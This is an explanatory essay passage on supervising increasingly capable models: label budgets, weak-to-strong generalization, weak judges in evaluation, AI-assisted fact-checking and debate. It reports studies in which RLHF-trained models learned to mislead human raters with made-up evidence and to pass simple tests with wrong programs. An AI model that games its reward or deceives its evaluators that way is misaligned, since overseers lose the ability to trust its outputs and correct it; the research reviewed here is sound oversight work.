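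If outputs become harder to judge and the bias of cheap labels doubles to 0.4, careful labels give lower error above a budget of about 25, slightly more than the price of one careful label. This is the simplest argument for spending more on careful labels as models improve, but it assumes that the careful raters don't become more biased too. If their bias rises to 0.35, careful labels are better only above a budget of 107, and no budget can bring the error below 0.12, three times the minimum for cheap labels before their bias doubled. If the careful raters become as biased as the cheap ones, cheap labels are better at every budget, because careful labels then only reduce random error, and cheap labels do that for less money.

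The choice therefore depends on the difference between the two squared biases, which a developer can't measure from the labels alone. Raters who make the same mistake will agree with each other, so high agreement isn't evidence of low bias.

### Raters' mistakes after training on their approval

Bias can also grow because the policy learns to exploit it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people misjudged a small model's output before and after training the model to win approval.

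In one task, 35 freelancers read a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

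The rewards in training imitated human approval. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before → after |
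|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, raters choosing between two answers ended up less accurate than chance. If each rater had a 58.5% chance of being wrong on every question, a majority of three would be wrong 63% of the time, so buying more labels per question would make the majority answer less accurate.

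Raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, whereas the original model's usually failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. On the questions, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled raters far less often.

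Researchers dispute how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task never saw the passage. The policy saw only the beginning of it, which wasn't enough to determine the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. In those cases, the model could learn to be persuasive but not to be right. When they reran one of the question-answering experiments with a newer model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

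Wen and colleagues responded that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval can reward misleading people, and they didn't repeat the human study. On the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the prompts, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

Raters' bias seems able to grow a great deal when neither the reward model nor the rater can check the facts, but the size of the effect in well-run training is unknown. The study collected only right/wrong verdicts, and Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit. Such a test would help decide how to divide a feedback budget.

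### Cheap labels for a model that knows more

A wrong label does less harm to a model that can already answer correctly. This is one explanation for why larger models needed fewer expert labels, and it is also the best argument for continuing to buy cheap labels.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a test of this effect, which they called *weak-to-strong generalization*. A small model learns a task from true labels and then stands in for the human rater. It labels new questions, making plenty of mistakes, and a large model trains on those labels. A second copy of the large model trains on true labels to show what was possible. The result is the share of the gap that the weak labels closed:

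share recovered = (strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on true labels − weak model)

If the strong model only copied its teacher, the share would be zero. Lang, Huang and Li (2026) ran the test with GPT-2 as the weak labeller and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the strong model in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

| Task | Weak labeller | Strong model, weak labels | Strong model, selective method | Strong model, true labels |
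|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| Yes/no questions on a passage | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| Reading with common sense | 67.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 89.7% |

The strong model always beat its teacher, but on the yes/no questions weak labels closed only 4% of the gap.

To improve results, Burns and colleagues proposed training the strong model partly on its own confident predictions, so that these could override the weak labels. This helped on the science questions but lowered accuracy on the yes/no questions to 62.2%, below the weak labeller, presumably because the strong model became more confident in its mistakes.

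Lang and colleagues let the strong model overrule weak labels selectively. They trained it to predict whether it could answer a question correctly, and when it put the probability above 80%, they used its own answer as the training label. Otherwise they used the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. This closed 65%, 15% and 35% of the gap on the three tasks, and between 41% and 71% with a better weak labeller. It never reached the accuracy of training on true labels, and the researchers still needed true labels from another dataset to train the model to predict when it could answer correctly.

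The best results so far come from discarding most of the weak labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to use the weak model's internal activity at the end of an answer to estimate whether the answer was correct. They then trained the strong model only on the labels with the highest estimates.

| Task | Weak labeller | Strong model | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Same number of true labels |
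|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and everyday knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-14B | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B (4.3%) | Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Trusted labels were either statistically indistinguishable from true labels or better for six of eight pairs of models on the knowledge questions, five of eight on chess, and two of four on mathematics. In the last row of the table, they did much worse than true labels.

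In chess, weak labels beat true ones mostly because of which puzzles the network selected as trusted, many of them easier than average. When the researchers kept those puzzles but replaced the weak model's moves with the official solutions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 43.6%. That was almost the same as its score with the weak labels and well above the 39.9% it reached with true labels on an ordinary set of puzzles. A developer with true labels could select puzzles in the same way.

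The comparison also uses equal numbers of labels, not equal spending. In one demonstration, holding errors below 10% meant keeping only 16% of the weak labels, so each label in the training set required collecting about six. If a true label cost 20 times as much as a weak one, six weak labels would still be much cheaper.

A more serious obstacle is that the network reads the labeller's internal state, which isn't possible when the labeller is a person. The network also needs true labels from a similar task, and it became less reliable when the task's format changed. The researchers leave noisy human labels to future work.

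### Why refining weak labels can fail

A strong model can also rewrite the weak labels before training on them, which is called *label refinement*. It reads several questions with weak answers, infers what kind of answer the labeller was aiming for, and writes better answers. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under certain assumptions, this method leaves an error that no amount of data removes.

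In their analysis, a language model has learned several ways of answering, and training changes how often it uses each one. Suppose it can answer medical questions either cautiously or reassuringly, and the developer wants only cautious answers. The weak labels come from someone who tries to be cautious but doesn't always succeed. If the strong model infers "cautious" from these examples 90% of the time and "reassuring" the other 10%, a tenth of the refined labels will be reassuring, no matter how many questions there are.

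Training directly on weak labels fails in this setting too, because the strong model learns the labeller's bias along with the task. The researchers also show that the data contain enough information to recover the right answers. They describe an idealised procedure that would do this by working backwards from how the weak labels mix the different kinds of answer, but it may be impractical for real tasks.

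The theorem shows only that refinement can fail, and other theoretical work, with different assumptions, proves that training on weak labels can succeed. The analysis also doesn't cover methods that discard doubtful labels, such as trust functions, which use true labels on a related task to learn when the weak labeller tends to be wrong. Both lines of work suggest that weak labels need some outside evidence about their errors, and in most of these experiments that evidence was a set of true labels.

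### What a weak judge can save in testing

The same difficulty arises when a developer tests a new model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose several models answer yes/no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

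A tester can correct a judge's bias with a few true labels. Suppose the judge approves 80% of a model's answers to 10,000 questions. On another 200 questions, the judge approves 82% of the answers, but true labels show that only 74% are correct. The judge's approval rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 questions is 72%.

How much this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With the judge's help, each true label is worth at most

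1 / (1 − ρ²)

true labels without it. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model answers correctly. (They assume the judge is right at least half the time.) The factor is then at most 2. A tester who would need 1,000 true labels without a judge still needs at least 500, even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited.

A judge that usually agrees with the truth doesn't necessarily reduce the number of true labels needed. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the truth 90% of the time but adds no information. A judge that rejects every wrong answer and one in nine right answers also has 90% agreement, but with its help each true label provides as much information as 1.8 true labels would without it.

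In experiments with exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor was usually well below 2. With right/wrong verdicts, it rose above 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge give probabilities helped a little.

The bound concerns evaluation, so it doesn't contradict the results on training. A model can learn from weak labels because it already knows many of the answers, but a tester can't assume the model has that knowledge, because that is what the test measures. The bound applies equally to human judges, such as crowd workers whose majority verdict is less accurate than the model. It doesn't apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could in principle make each true label as useful as 20 would otherwise be.

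### Helping people judge

A developer can also use a model to make each human rating more accurate, as the Skywork team did with search tools and written guidelines. An early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built in 2024 to find mistakes in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Such critics can also report problems that don't exist (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026).

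Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what kind of help works when people judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers are accurate. They used 1,918 sentences with carefully checked labels. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for one person and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

People were still better on the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. The human majority was right on 71.3% of them and the fact-checker on 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either people or the AI alone, with a seventh of the human labels.

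The researchers then tried nine ways to help raters with the harder sentences. Only one clearly improved accuracy, which was to show raters the search results and the quotations the fact-checker had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. If the errors are random, each label then carries 0.16 bits of information instead of 0.11, so the help is worthwhile if ratings take less than about 1.5 times as long with it. With a majority vote of raters who had this evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

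When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence were correct about 86% of the time, compared with 79.3% with the evidence alone and 71.3% with no help. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This is another way for systematic error to enter human labels, because a wrong verdict pushes everyone who sees it in the same direction.

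The evidence also stopped helping as raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool, individual raters without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference on the hard sentences, and showing the full output with its confidence made raters less accurate. A developer who keeps the same raters for months may gain more from their experience than from the assistant, and should keep checking whether the assistant still helps.

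A very small study suggests how a shared assistant can make raters' opinions less independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement could mean that the critique was right or that it anchored all four raters. If it anchored them, the developer has paid for four ratings that provide little more information than one.

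### Two advisers instead of one

One way to keep an assistant from steering the rater is to add a second one that argues the opposite. In a *debate*, two copies of a model defend different answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 507 people in five experiments. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read an exchange of three short turns per side, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken view of the topic.

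| What people read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single adviser, who answered questions | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a weighted vote of several people | 45.8% | 65.3% |

An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor, and a single such label carries less than 0.02 bits. But crossing 50% matters more than that figure suggests. When raters are more often wrong than right about a question, adding votes makes the majority less accurate, and once they are more often right, adding votes helps. (These are averages over many statements, so some will still be on the wrong side.)

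The single adviser was at a disadvantage because it argued for each of the two statements equally often and so was wrong half the time. A real assistant should be right more often, so the comparison mainly shows what happens when the adviser can't be trusted. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that earlier experiments had the same design and also found that judges did worse with one adviser than with a debate.

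Debate isn't reliably better than giving people evidence. Jain and colleagues also showed some raters two opposing AI arguments, and those raters did no better than raters with no help. The debate had only one round, and the raters could search the web for themselves.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gave mixed results in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. When groups of similar models discussed their verdicts, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one. In more varied groups, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often. A varied panel is therefore probably a better use of money than more copies of the same judge.

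None of these methods automatically stays effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes earlier work in which larger models were better critics but also produced answers that were harder to criticise. It also cites a comparison in which debate succeeded more often than three other ways of supervising a stronger system, but every method succeeded less often as the gap in ability grew.

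### Answers that a program can check

For some work, the developer doesn't need a rater to judge correctness. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, however long the proof is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove, but that is a much smaller job and worth giving to an expert.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how far such checks can replace human labels. A program can also check final answers against known solutions, and code against tests, for any number of attempts. The people who write the tests and reference answers still influence the reward, but they no longer judge each output. Weak tests also cause systematic errors, as Wen and colleagues found when their model learned to pass simple tests with wrong programs.

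Creative writing, open-ended questions and long tasks with several acceptable outcomes have no such check. Developers can use reward models, rubrics or the model's own confidence instead, but Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.
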